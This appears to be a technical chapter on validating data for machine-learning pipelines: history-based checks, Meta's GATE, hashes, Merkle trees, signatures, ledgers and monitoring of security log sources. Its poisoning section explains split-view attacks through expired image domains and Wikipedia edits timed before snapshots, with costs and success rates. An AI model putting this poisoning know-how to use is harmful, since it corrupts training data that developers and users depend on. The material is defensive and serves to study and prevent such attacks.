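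### Auto-Validate by-History

Auto-Validate by-History, the 2023 successor to Auto-Validate, learns from past batches of the same feed rather than from the whole data lake, and it handles numbers as well as text. The user sets a maximum rate of false alarms, such as 0.1 per cent, and the system chooses the metrics and their allowed ranges for each column.

It first builds many possible bands for each metric and calculates an upper limit on how often each would raise a false alarm. For any metric that varies around a stable mean, Chebyshev's inequality limits this rate to (*σ* / *β*)², where *σ* is the metric's standard deviation and *β* is the distance from the mean to the edge of the band. In an example from Tu and colleagues, a column's completeness averages 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.01. A band from 0.85 to 0.95 will raise a false alarm on at most (0.01 / 0.05)² = 4 per cent of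 good batches, and a band from 0.80 to 1.00 on at most 1 per cent.

This limit assumes the worst case, so it is often far too high. For distance measures, only a large value is suspicious, so Cantelli's inequality gives a slightly lower limit of *σ*² / (*β*² + *σ*²). For counts and means, Tu and colleagues assume a normal distribution, reasoning that these metrics add up many independent values. For a batch of sign-ins four standard deviations from the average, Chebyshev's limit is one false alarm in 16 weekdays, while the normal distribution predicts one in about 16,000, or one in 60 years. But a public holiday keeps thousands of people away at once, so sign-ins are not independent, and false alarms will be more frequent than the normal distribution predicts.

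The system then estimates which errors each band would catch. Tu and colleagues collected ten common types of error from earlier research, including empty values, changed units and misspellings, and varied their size to get 60 faults. The system inserts each fault into a good batch and records which bands raise an alarm. It repeatedly adds the band that catches the most new faults relative to the false alarms it adds, until the total reaches the permitted limit. This does not always find the best combination, but it catches at least about 32 per cent as many of the inserted faults as the best combination would. The resulting checks are short enough for an engineer to read and approve, with a median of three conditions for a column of numbers and two for a column of text.

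Tu and colleagues followed 1,000 numeric columns and 1,000 text columns from production pipelines at Microsoft through 60 consecutive runs, though they describe the data as 2,000 pipelines. For each column, the system looked at 30 runs and judged the next one, then moved forward one run at a time, for 60,000 tests in all. The researchers counted any alarm in these tests as false, because a manual inspection of 100 columns had found no errors. In another 40,000 tests, they replaced the next batch with a similar column from elsewhere in the data lake, which the system should have flagged.

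Auto-Validate by-History had the best combination of precision and recall among more than 20 methods. TensorFlow Data Validation and Deequ had high precision but low recall because their standard settings did not adapt to each column. Auto-Validate by-History worked best with 28 days of history, but seven days were enough for competitive results. It took 1.6 seconds to check a column of 100,000 rows, the number of sign-ins on one weekday.

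Precision would be much lower in daily use, because four in ten of the tests contained a fault, whereas most real batches are good. Most of the faults were artificial. Data engineers could identify only three real incidents, and the system detected all three. The inserted unit changes multiplied values by 10, 100 or 1,000, while a change from kilometres to miles multiplies them by only 0.62. A system that sets its bands to catch the larger changes may make them too wide to catch this smaller one.

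### Why Meta's engineers silenced their alerts

Meta's engineers first tried a much simpler check, which alerted the engineer on duty if the completeness of a feature dropped by more than 30 per cent. So many of the alerts were false alarms that the engineers silenced them. Some got better results by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took months, and the best threshold differed a great deal between datasets. They eventually gave up the method.

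Alerts about changes such as a 30 per cent drop were usually correct about the data, but the engineers only wanted to know about changes that would make the next model worse. Among tens of thousands of features, software bugs almost always corrupt a few, and a model's predictions usually stay just as good when an unimportant feature breaks. Many features also overlap. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* mentions separate features for whether somebody watched a video for one, two or five seconds. One bug in the video log would break all of them and trigger an alert for each.

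The team at Meta therefore developed GATE, which monitors groups of related features. Every day it computes six metrics for each feature: completeness, mean, standard deviation, the number of distinct values, the share of the most common value, and the Wasserstein distance from the previous day. It converts each metric into a z-score, which is how many standard deviations the metric is from its average over the past week. With 20,000 features, this gives 120,000 z-scores a day.

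GATE then uses about a month of these daily metrics to find features that rise and fall together, and averages the z-scores within each group. Suppose ten features in the sign-in feed all count failed passwords over different periods. If one has a z-score of 5 by chance and the others have 0.5, the group's average is only 0.95, which doesn't raise an alarm. If a fault in the password log pushes all ten to 5, the average is 5. GATE compares the day's averages with those of earlier days when the models worked well, and raises an alarm if they differ greatly from even the most similar of those days.

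Averaging across a group of features hides a change in only one of them, and *Moving Fast With Broken Data* observes that an engineering bug typically breaks a single feature. Missing such a bug is acceptable if the other features in the group give the model the same information. It would matter if the model relied most on the broken feature.

The groups also help engineers find the cause of a problem. In one case, a model with more than 10,000 features had been performing badly for several days. Most of its features had at least one unusual metric, so a list of those features was useless. The group that GATE ranked as most unusual contained many features related to audio, and the engineers realised that the fault involved sound.

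The researchers tested GATE on two Instagram datasets from the summer of 2022. Each covered about a month and had at least 20,000 features, which models used to predict whether a person would click on a recommended post. A day counted as a failure if the model's errors rose, its probabilities became unreliable or clicks fell by more than a set amount. For each method, the researchers measured precision at the alarm threshold that caught 90 per cent of the failures. GATE's precision was 2.9 times that of the nearest-neighbour method from Redyuk and colleagues on one dataset and 1.3 times on the other, an average of 2.1.

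*Moving Fast With Broken Data* gives two reasons for the difference. The older method treats every feature as equally important, and its rescaling of the metrics lets a change in one feature distort the others. But on the second dataset, GATE's precision averaged over all possible thresholds was only 0.9 times that of the older method. Failures were unusually common in that dataset, occurring on 44 to 59 per cent of days depending on the definition.

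The test was also small. Under the strictest definition, about five of the roughly 30 days in the first dataset (17 per cent) were failures, so one or two extra false alarms would noticeably change the precision. The researchers chose the thresholds after they knew which days had failed, so an engineer setting a threshold in advance would probably do worse.

GATE needs at least a week of data before its alarms are useful. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* suggests that a simple completeness check may be better during that first week and for models with only a few features. The sign-in feed has a few dozen features, so it probably does not need GATE.

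### Work from 2025 and 2026

These three systems date from 2021 to 2023, but their measures are still the usual ones. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry publications and listed the techniques in each. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic appears in 19 of them as a measure of data drift, more than any other named measure. Meta tried and rejected this statistic, although Meta's datasets were far larger than most. The stability index appears in nine publications and the largest change in a category's share in two. Nine use the share of missing values to check data quality.

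Few of these methods have a record in real use. A second review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), examined 94 sources, 78 of which present a monitoring method or tool. Of those 78, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine report tests in live production. The review also found that programs now do most of the observing and detecting, while people still do much of the work of setting up checks and responding to alarms.

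Some newer systems look for errors that a band on one metric would miss. *Automated Data Quality Validation in an End-to-End GNN Framework* (2025) argues that experts often have to adjust the rules that Deequ and TensorFlow Data Validation generate before those rules can detect hidden relationships in the data. The paper uses a graph neural network, a model that learns from connections between items, to validate the data directly. In the sign-in feed, one hidden relationship might be between an account's office and its usual network address.

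*BaseCamp* (2026) uses an AI agent to monitor DNA sequencing, where every step can finish without an error and still produce a bad result. The agent compares the metrics from all steps of a batch with their distributions in comparable earlier runs. In one example, no threshold on a single step would have caught the problem. The agent detected anomalies a median of less than one hour after a batch finished. Staff had previously noticed the same kinds of anomaly after a median of six days, and only when a later result looked implausible. The test used past runs in which experts had already identified the anomalies, so it provides little evidence about whether the agent can detect problems that experts missed.

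Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait for repeated warnings. *MEDIC* (2025) describes a neural network that monitors particle detector data in short, successive windows of time. The network wrongly flags about 18 per cent of good windows, so the paper proposes alerting staff only after several flagged windows in a row. If the errors were independent, three good windows in a row would all be flagged only 0.6 per cent of the time. The real figure is likely to be higher because neighbouring windows probably resemble each other. Waiting for three windows may be only a brief delay for a physicist, but for a feed with one batch a day, it would mean that the AI system used bad data for three days.

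### What the history leaves out

All these methods use past data as the standard for good data. Tu and colleagues assume that the earlier batches contain no errors, because engineers normally check the first few runs of a new pipeline by hand. If nobody did, an old error becomes part of the baseline, and the system raises an alarm when somebody corrects it. A rolling baseline also follows slow changes, so after a few months it may accept data very different from what the model was trained on. An attacker can exploit this by gradually shifting the baseline.

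A batch can match its history perfectly and still be false. The number of records, the mean distance and the share of phones would all be normal if somebody replaced this Tuesday's sign-ins with a copy of last Tuesday's and changed only the dates. But the feed would be missing all of this Tuesday's real sign-ins, including any by an intruder.

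## Verifying where data came from and that it is unchanged

The copied Tuesday data passes because rules and baselines check only the data's content, and anyone who controls the content can make it look normal. An intruder inside the company's network can read the schema, study a month of logs and write false records that fit both. More sensitive statistics would not help, because the intruder can compute them too.

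Security engineers therefore try to base trust on who produced the data and on proof that nobody has altered it since, rather than on how the data looks. Such a proof needs no threshold. A public holiday with 30,000 sign-ins raises no alarm, because every record still comes from the right server. The check fails if even one of 100,000 records has been changed, although that change would be too small to notice in the daily averages.

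### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short code called a digest. The same data always produces the same digest, while a tiny change produces a completely different one. With the widely used SHA-256, the digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) notes that it is also very hard to find two inputs with the same digest, or an input that produces a given digest. Anyone who knows a file's correct digest can compute the digest of their own copy, and if the two match, the copy is almost certainly identical to the original.

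A single digest shows that a file has changed but not where. A Merkle tree narrows this down by hashing each record separately and then hashing the digests in pairs until only one, the root, is left. If *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, the root for four records *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* is:

root = *H*( *H*(*H*(*a*) ‖ *H*(*b*)) ‖ *H*(*H*(*c*) ‖ *H*(*d*)) )

Changing *c* changes its digest, the digest of the pair *c* and *d*, and the root. Someone with the trees of both versions can follow the differences down to *c*. The tree also allows a short proof that one record belongs to a dataset. The proof needs only one digest per level, or 17 digests for a day's 100,000 sign-ins.

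*Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (Ali and Cassioli, 2026) presents a method that hashes every cell of a table together with its column name and row number, so comparing hashes identifies the exact cell that changed. A conventional tree with one hash per row would leave 30 cells to inspect in a 30-column table. The method took 4 to 30 times as long as the conventional one on tables of 50 rows, but never more than a second in any test. At the measured speed of about 0.13 milliseconds per cell, hashing a day of sign-ins with six fields each would take about 80 seconds.

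To find out what changed in a file, the user needs an authentic copy to compare it with, and anyone who has that copy could use it instead. Knowing what changed still matters when a model has already learned from the altered file. If two labels out of 100,000 are wrong, a small retraining may be enough, whereas thousands of wrong labels call for a full investigation.

### Signatures

A digest on the same website as the file protects against accidents, but an attacker who can replace the file can usually replace the digest too. A digital signature closes this gap in three steps:

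1. The publisher creates two linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have.
2. The publisher computes the file's digest and uses the private key to produce a signature for it.
3. The recipient computes the digest of the file that arrived and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits.

A signature check fails if the file has changed since it was signed, or if someone without the private key signed it. The recipient still has to know that the public key belongs to the publisher. One solution is to use certificate authorities, which check identities and vouch for keys. Sigstore, a signing system for open-source software, instead ties each signature to the signer's login identity and records it in a public log.

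### Append-only ledgers

A dishonest or hacked publisher could sign two versions of a dataset and send them to different people, or replace last year's version and sign the new one. An append-only ledger makes this visible. It is a list of digests to which people can add entries but from which they cannot remove any. In a simple design, each entry *eₙ* has a digest *hₙ* that also depends on the digest before it:

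*hₙ* = *H*(*eₙ* ‖ *hₙ*₋₁)

If somebody alters an old entry, every later digest changes, so anyone who has kept a recent one will notice. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, propose public logs of this kind so that users can confirm they have all received the same dataset.

Ali and Cassioli put their digests on a public blockchain, a ledger with no single operator whom users have to trust. Anyone can add an entry, so an entry proves only that some account registered a digest at a certain time. Users have to learn which account is the publisher's from another source, such as the publisher's website.

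### One file from curator to training run

Suppose a university group publishes a file of past sign-ins, each labelled honest or a takeover, and the company wants to add it to its training data. The group is the curator, the person or organisation that compiles and publishes a dataset. It computes the file's Merkle root, signs the root, enters it in a public ledger and uploads the file to a website that distributes datasets.

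When the company downloads the file, its program recomputes the root, verifies the signature and looks up the ledger entry. This detects any change made on the website or during the download, but not a label that was already wrong when the group signed.

Before the file enters the company's systems, another program can check whether the evidence is good enough. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate that reads signed statements about an item's origin and version, then admits, quarantines or blocks it. The gate would quarantine an unsigned file until somebody reviewed it. It uses existing software security tools. One of them, in-toto, links signed records of each production step, and another, SLSA, grades how far a user can trust the record of how software was built (*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, 2026). Tan and colleagues have not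 yet measured how much delay their gate would add or how many harmless files it would hold up.

The company's engineers then convert the file into the features that the model uses. This changes the data, so the university's signature no longer matches. The conversion program has to sign its output and record the digest of its input so that an auditor can trace the features back to the original file.

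The last check comes just before training. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which proposes such a pipeline for audio data, has the training program verify the Merkle root before it loads anything and stop if the root is wrong. This catches edits an employee makes to the stored file months after it arrived. Gan and Ghodsi cite sabotage by an intern at ByteDance as a reason to check data and models before every use.

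### What the checks cost

Hashing a large dataset before every training run takes time, so *Sentry* hashes the data on the graphics processor as it loads. Training programs usually shuffle records from several suppliers, which would change the root of an ordinary Merkle tree. *Sentry* instead adds up the digests of each supplier's records as they arrive. The sum is the same whatever order the records arrive in, and at the end the program compares it with the total that the supplier signed.

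Gan and Ghodsi tested this on 50,000 small images and 40,000 short texts, in batches of 32. The checks took 13 per cent of the time needed to load and prepare the images and 5 per cent for the texts. On an ordinary processor, they took 41 and 76 per cent respectively. The digests increased storage by 6.5 per cent for the images and 5 per cent for the texts. The sum is complete only after the program has read the whole dataset, so a model may already have trained once on altered records before the check fails. Checking the data before loading it avoids this but delays the start of training.

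*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a system from Intel Labs, covers the whole path from dataset to finished model. At each stage, a small program hashes all inputs and outputs and signs a record of what happened, which includes the digest of the previous stage's record. The stages run in a protected area of the processor, so that even the company operating the computers cannot easily interfere. In preliminary tests, which included further training of the language model BERT, *Atlas* increased training time by less than 8 per cent.

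Most organisations can bear these overheads, although the researchers measured them on small datasets and prototypes. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a shift in research from logs that anybody with access can edit to records that others can verify cryptographically.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

*AI Data Security* is the main government document on this subject. The NSA wrote it with CISA (the American agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure), the FBI, and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

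The agencies organise their advice around three risks. The first is the data supply chain, which covers data that comes from others or that an organisation fails to protect after receiving it. The second is maliciously modified data, though here they also discuss unintentional problems such as missing descriptions, statistical bias and duplicate records. The third is drift, which they distinguish from an attack mainly by how abruptly the data changes.

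They ask curators to:

- attach a hash to every piece of raw data that a dataset refers to
- download the data again from time to time, and remove or flag anything that has changed
- certify at publication that, to the best of their ability, the dataset contains nothing malicious or inaccurate

They ask organisations that use the data to:

- check the hashes during download and discard whatever does not match
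- inspect a dataset before storing it, and sign it on arrival
- keep it in an append-only, signed database where feasible, and store each lasting change as a new entry
- stop a training run if the database fails its check, then audit the database for changes
- consider demanding formal certification from suppliers of datasets and models

Three of the document's ten general practices concern provenance, hashes and signatures. The others are mostly ordinary data security, such as encryption, access control and safe deletion. The agencies also recommend signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge. *Sentry* uses an older type, ECDSA, which does not meet this standard.

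The hash checks are precise enough for a programmer to implement, but certification is much weaker. The agencies want suppliers to certify that their data contains no *known* compromised material, and a supplier who has never looked for any could honestly sign that. The agencies concede that nobody can yet prescribe an exact method for filtering data collected from the whole web. They advise organisations not to use such data for now if they cannot examine it properly.

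### Linked images that change after listing

Much of the guidance on large datasets is based on 2023 research by Carlini and colleagues, who found two weaknesses in how people collect training data from the web.

The first affects datasets that consist of links. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses of images, each with a caption. The curators do not distribute the images, partly because of copyright and storage costs, so each user has to download them. The curator may have seen a harmless picture in 2021, but the user gets whatever is at that address today. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, someone else can buy the name and put anything at the old addresses. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the user see different data.

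They estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 per cent of the images in each dataset they priced. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images, a share that earlier research suggests can be enough for some attacks. The guidance repeats the $60 figure and says that effective control would cost roughly $1,000 in many cases. Even new datasets are exposed. When COYO-700M was released, after nearly a year of collection, 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired sites that anyone could buy for under $1,000 in total.

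To find out whether people still download these lists, the researchers bought some of the expired domain names and counted requests. In six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They served no images and found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack on the two datasets they examined.

The defence is to publish a SHA-256 digest of each image along with its address. A downloading program then discards any image whose digest differs. Six datasets added digests after the researchers contacted their curators, and the most popular downloading tool gained an option to check them. Digests help only if the downloading program checks them. Two older face datasets already had digests, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

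This defence stops the attack completely but discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original digests. A website that resizes a picture changes its digest. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes slightly, would keep more images, but an attacker can design a harmful image with the same hash.

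The prices and percentages date from 2022 and 2023, and the datasets have changed since. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the original release of LAION-5B, a larger successor to LAION-400M, is no longer available because of concerns about illegal and unsafe images. A large portion of the images it linked to have also disappeared. The attack was cheap, but the 2023 figures are a poor guide to how much of a particular dataset an attacker could buy today.

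### Edits made just before a snapshot

The other weakness affects datasets made from websites that anyone can edit. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, but AI developers train on snapshots of the whole site, which appear twice a month on a known schedule. A false edit that is on a page when the snapshot program reads it stays in that snapshot, even if a volunteer removes the edit ten minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of deliberately timed edit "frontrunning."

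The researchers used past snapshots and 18 months of edits to estimate, without making any edits themselves, that an attacker could get false text into 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles. The guidance quotes this as "as much as 6.5%". The estimate leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users, so a real attacker would probably achieve much less across the whole site. It also assumes only one attempt per article, so an attacker targeting a few particular articles might do better. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more vulnerable than the English one, and the median for the group was 8.2 per cent.

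Hashes do not help here, because the false edit is already in the official snapshot when somebody computes its hash. The defence is to force attackers to keep a false edit live for longer to get it into the snapshot. Wikipedia could do this by reading its articles in random order over 24 hours. Since volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, a false edit made at a random moment would then miss the snapshot about 90 per cent of the time, provided that the attacker did not keep restoring it.

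Alternatively, Wikipedia could delay each snapshot by a day and apply the corrections trusted editors make in that time. The researchers estimate that this would remove 90 per cent of false edits, compared with 50 per cent with a five-minute delay. Neither method works against an edit that looks correct to human readers, and less popular articles have fewer readers to notice one.

### Valid signatures on false data

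A matching hash proves that data is unchanged, but the data may still be wrong. If the sign-in servers start recording distances in miles, they will attach valid signatures to the wrong distances. Hashes and signatures therefore cannot replace rules and baselines, which can catch some of these errors.

A live feed, such as this morning's sign-ins, is harder to check than the university's file because there is no digest from before the company received it. The company's collector can hash each line on arrival, but the hash can only reveal changes made after that. If an intruder altered a line on its way from the server, the collector will hash and store the altered version.

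Signing log lines at the source protects them from the moment the server writes them. Suppose each sign-in server numbers and timestamps its lines, then signs them in small groups. An intruder who replaces this Tuesday's lines with last Tuesday's must either leave the old dates and numbers, which the collector will detect, or change them, which invalidates the signatures. Deleting lines leaves a gap in the numbering. To go undetected, the intruder would have to take over the server itself and have it sign the false lines.

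Content credentials apply the same idea to pictures, video and other media. A credential is signed information attached to a file that records who made the file, what tools they used and how it was later edited. Spoczynski and colleagues use the format of C2PA, the main standard for these credentials, to record the history of datasets and models. The guidance recommends credentials but warns that they cannot show whether a picture is "true". They identify who vouches for the picture, and the user still has to decide whether to believe that person. A genuine picture may lack credentials, because its creator has to choose to add them.

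### Agreement among independent sources

The best defence against a source that signs false data is a second source that the attacker does not control. The company's remote-access gateway keeps its own record of the 4,000 connections it handles each day, so every sign-in through the gateway should appear both there and in the sign-in server's log. An intruder who has taken over only the sign-in server can delete a sign-in from its log, but the gateway's record will still include the connection, with no matching sign-in in the server's log.

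This works only if the sources are independent. If one forwarding program carries both logs, an intruder who controls that program can alter both. A comparison also will not reveal an error that the sources share, such as the wrong time from a clock they both use.

Agreement between websites may be the only check for data collected from the whole web, because such data has neither a trusted curator nor an original version to hash. The NSA suggests that a developer could accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to alter all of them. But websites copy from one another, so many copies may come from one source. The rule would also discard anything true that only one site has published. Carlini and colleagues leave the details to later research, because a good rule depends on how the developer will use the data.

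### Source checks and the rest of the pipeline

Even a good source check does little if nobody uses its result later. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) reviews 27 studies of AI in machines such as vehicles and networks of industrial sensors. Eleven of the studies monitor the model's inputs or predictions while it is running, seven deal with the identity of sources or the history of data, and only three deal with protecting training data or model updates from corruption. None of the studies follows data from its source to the running system, and the review found that source checks were only weakly linked to what happens in training and operation.

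The reviewers warn that an error at the source can become part of the baseline, so the monitor misses it. In an aircraft maintenance simulation they cite, a sensor that gradually lost accuracy lowered the model's recall from 91.1 to 78.3 per cent over successive rounds of training. The reviewers pieced the full sequence together from several studies, which one person selected and classified. The conclusion may not apply to data outside this field, such as security logs.

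The remedy would be fairly simple for the sign-in feed. The company could store the signature check result with each batch and exclude failed batches from both the training data and the baseline. If it later discovered that an intruder had controlled a server for two weeks, it could use the same records to find every batch the server had signed in that time and every model trained on those batches.

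## Monitoring the logs that security detection depends on

A signature check can only test records that arrive. If each server numbers its log lines, a deleted line leaves a gap, but the collector can detect the gap only when a later line arrives. If the forwarding program on the remote-access gateway crashes, no later line arrives to reveal the gap, and the other 96,000 records in the day's batch all pass the signature check.

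When the takeover model gives an intruder's sign-in too low a score, an analyst can still find the record later, and engineers can use it to train a better model. Neither is possible if the record never reaches the collector, and a better model would not help because it would have nothing to score. An intruder who controls a machine may also be able to switch off its logging, so a source that stops sending records can be the first visible sign of an attack. Many security teams therefore treat a silent or damaged log source as a security event until someone finds the cause.

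In its Logging Reference Architecture, released in August 2026 for American federal agencies, CISA describes logging infrastructure as "a security-critical capability whose compromise can blind detection" (quoted in Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*). CISA also warns that a connected source can still be useless in an incident if its data arrives late, lacks important details or has unreliable timestamps.

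Detecting an attack can depend on a single log. In 2023, a state-linked group broke into Microsoft's email service and stole more than 60,000 emails from the US State Department. Federal officials discovered the attack by reviewing their own logs, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Microsoft then faced heavy criticism for reserving some of its detailed logs for customers with premium accounts.

### Checks on each log source

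A team cannot tell that a machine's logs are missing unless it knows that the machine should be sending them. It therefore needs an inventory of expected sources, which a program compares each day with the sources that sent logs. The inventory has to come from somewhere other than the SIEM, such as purchasing records, because a server that has never sent a log does not appear in the SIEM.

A heartbeat is a short message that a forwarding program sends at fixed intervals, such as once a minute, whether or not anyone signs in. Heartbeats help distinguish a broken source from a quiet one. If the gateway handles about 400 sign-ins an hour during the day, five minutes without one almost certainly means a fault. At three in the morning it may handle six an hour, so five-minute gaps are normal. A limit of five minutes without a heartbeat works at both times. But a program that has lost permission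 to read the sign-in log might keep sending heartbeats while forwarding no sign-in records.

Counting the records from each source separately catches that failure. Losing the gateway's 4,000 sign-ins lowers the total by only 0.8 standard deviations, but if the gateway's own count has a standard deviation of 200, the same loss lowers that count by 20 standard deviations. An hourly count would trigger an alert within about an hour.

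More counts also mean more false alarms. If the company has 200 log sources, each with a band of three standard deviations, and the counts follow a normal distribution, daily checks would raise about one false alarm every two days, and hourly checks about 13 a day. The company could instead check every source for complete silence and use hourly bands only for the few whose loss would matter most.

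A day without records also widens the rolling band, as a public holiday does. After one such day, the gateway's lower limit is negative, so a second day without records passes the check. The alarm should therefore stay open until the records return, and the baseline should exclude the days without them.

Delay is the time between an event and the arrival of its record at the collector. It matters even if every record eventually arrives and the daily count is normal. If records of failed sign-ins reach the collector two hours late, the model's input will show no failed attempts in the past hour when it scores the successful sign-in that follows them.

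Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured the effect of delay in a simulated company with 200 employees, 35 log sources and 26 types of attack. One detector raised an alert a median of 3 seconds after an attack's first event. The median rose to 260 seconds when the system released alerts every five minutes, and to 39 minutes when it released them hourly. In another test, where some records arrived hours late and 2 per cent never arrived, the same detector's recall fell from 0.62 to 0.58, mostly because of the missing records.

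Parsing failures often follow a software update that changes a log's format. The failure rate needs to be checked separately for each source, because if every line from the gateway failed to parse, the rate for the whole feed would be only 4 per cent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, joint guidance with agencies from eight other countries, recommends automatically converting logs to a consistent format and warns that logs from cloud software can change without notice.

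A parser can also read a line without error and leave a field empty, so the share of filled fields needs a separate check for each source. Fields that identify an account or device are especially important, because detectors use them to connect records from different logs. Canale deleted up to 30 per cent of these identifiers at random. A detector that adds up evidence about each person or machine found as many attacks as before, but its false alarms rose from 31 to 38 a day. False alarms from another detector, which learns each person's normal behaviour, rose from 318 to 512 a day.

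Clock errors are easy to mistake for delays. If the gateway's clock is two hours slow, every record seems to arrive two hours late. The collector can detect this by querying the gateway's current time. A fast clock is easier to recognise, because records seem to arrive before the events happened. The Australian guidance recommends a single date format, more than one time source in case the main one fails, and Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which has no time zones or daylight saving.

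Test events check the whole path at once. Every ten minutes, a program could sign in to a dummy account through the gateway, look for the record in the SIEM, and check its fields and how long it took to arrive. Once a day, the program could enter twenty wrong passwords and then the right one, which should trigger the SIEM's rule for password guessing. If no alert appears, something between the gateway and the alert is broken, and the checks on the individual stages can help locate the fault. The engineers must keep these records out of the training data, or the model may learn that twenty wrong passwords followed by a right one are harmless.

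### What silence does to a learned detector

When a gateway stops sending logs, the model can also wrongly score the sign-ins it still receives. Suppose an intruder signs in to an employee's account from abroad through the gateway at ten o'clock, and the employee signs in at the office at eleven. With both records, the model would detect that nobody could have travelled that far in an hour. Without the gateway's record, it compares the eleven o'clock sign-in with the employee's last one, made at the same desk the evening before, and the sign-in looks normal because the distance is zero.

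The program that computes the features cannot distinguish "no sign-ins" from "no records of sign-ins" unless a health check reports which sources are down. With that information, it could mark the distance as unknown instead of zero. Analysts in the SOC would also know why they were getting fewer alerts, which they might otherwise mistake for a quiet day.

A gap in the logs does more damage if engineers retrain the model on data from that period. Suppose the gateway's logs are missing for a month and the new model learns only from that month, so its training data includes no gateway sign-ins. When the logs return, 4,000 legitimate sign-ins a day may look unfamiliar to the model. If it flags one in ten, analysts get 400 extra false alarms a day.

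The model also has fewer attacks to learn from. If four of the company's ten daily takeovers come through the gateway, 80 of the month's 200 examples are missing, and all 80 are the same kind of attack. The hold-out test will not reveal this because its records have the same gap.

Some detectors can learn from a gap in the logs without being retrained, because they keep learning while they run, as the behaviour baselines in Canale's simulation do. For these detectors and for those that are retrained, the remedy is the same as for failed signature checks, which is to store the result of the check with each batch and leave the affected periods out of the data the detector learns from.

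### Microsoft's lost logs

In September 2024, Microsoft lost some of the security logs it collects for its customers, including sign-in logs from Entra, its service for managing accounts. According to the company's preliminary review, quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, a fix for its log collection service triggered a bug in an internal monitoring agent, a program that uploads log data. From 23:00 UTC on 2 September, some of these agents failed to upload properly.

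Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September. Two weeks later, its engineers began periodically restarting the agents or their servers as a partial workaround. Some of the data is permanently lost. In its notice to customers, which Business Insider first reported, Microsoft gave the dates of the gap as 2 to 19 September. According to a later account by CISO2CISO, also based on the company's review, the problems continued until 3 October for some services.

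No customer-facing service went down, according to a summary of the review by Ferreira, in *Multiple Services*. Customers could still sign in, but the records of their sign-ins were lost. The loss also affected Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, and may have prevented some customers from detecting threats. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it had notified all affected customers, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and had not been notified.

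Several of the checks would have been little use to a customer, because the logs were, in Microsoft's words, "partially incomplete" rather than missing entirely. If the company in the running example lost 10 per cent of its sign-in records, its total would fall to 90,000, which is two standard deviations below the average and would not raise an alarm. The company could not compare lines sent with lines received, because a cloud customer sees only the logs that the provider delivers.

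Test sign-ins would have had a better chance of revealing the missing records. At one every ten minutes, the company would make 144 a day and expect about 14 to go missing. Even if the provider lost only 1 per cent of records at random, the company would have a 76 per cent chance of noticing within a day. But only some of Microsoft's agents failed. If all the test records went through a working agent, they would all arrive, so the company should send them from several places and through several services.

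### Evidence lost in conversion

A log that arrives complete and on time can still lose evidence when a program converts it to a standard format. These formats let one detection rule work on logs from many products. *Beyond Collection* (Holeman, Hastings and Vaidyan, 2026) measured the loss for three of them: Splunk's CIM, Elastic's ECS, and OCSF, which a group of vendors developed.

The researchers attacked 50 vulnerable programs in isolated test environments, using flaws that let an outsider run commands on the machine. Each attack had three stages: breaking in, running a program on the machine, and connecting back to the attacker. The researchers kept the raw data and converted it to each format. A language model then listed signs of the attack, such as a web server starting a command shell, and the researchers corrected its errors by hand.

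The raw data contained 743 such signs. CIM preserved 63 per cent of them, OCSF 58 per cent and ECS 57 per cent. They preserved only 43 to 50 per cent of the signs of the connection back to the attacker, the lowest share for any type of sign.

The researchers also looked for conclusive evidence of each stage and got the same result with all three formats. They found conclusive evidence of the break-in in 13 of the 50 attacks, of the program in 38 and of the connection back in 45. Only ten attacks had conclusive evidence of every stage.

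Most of the invisible break-ins were hidden because none of the three formats requires a log to include the body of a web request, which is where a browser usually puts the contents of a form. This hid the break-in for 27 of the 40 attacks on web services. Attacks that put their commands in the web address were all visible. No break-in was visible for the ten attacks on other services, because the standard network logs record who connected to whom but not what they sent.

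Recording every request body would put passwords in the log, because a sign-in form normally sends the password in the body. Holeman and colleagues acknowledge that the formats omit this data for legitimate reasons of privacy and storage.

The figure of ten attacks in 50 understates how useful the formats are for detection. An alert needs only one conclusive sign, and 45 attacks left one when they connected back. An investigator who wants to know how the intruder got in also needs evidence from the earlier stages, and would find no conclusive evidence of the break-in for 37 attacks.

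The format comparison covers only the fields that each format requires, and all three allow a company to add more. The test environments contained no ordinary activity, so the study measures whether the evidence is in the log, but not whether a detector would find it among millions of harmless records. All the attacks were on Linux systems and followed the same pattern, so the percentages could be quite different for account takeovers.

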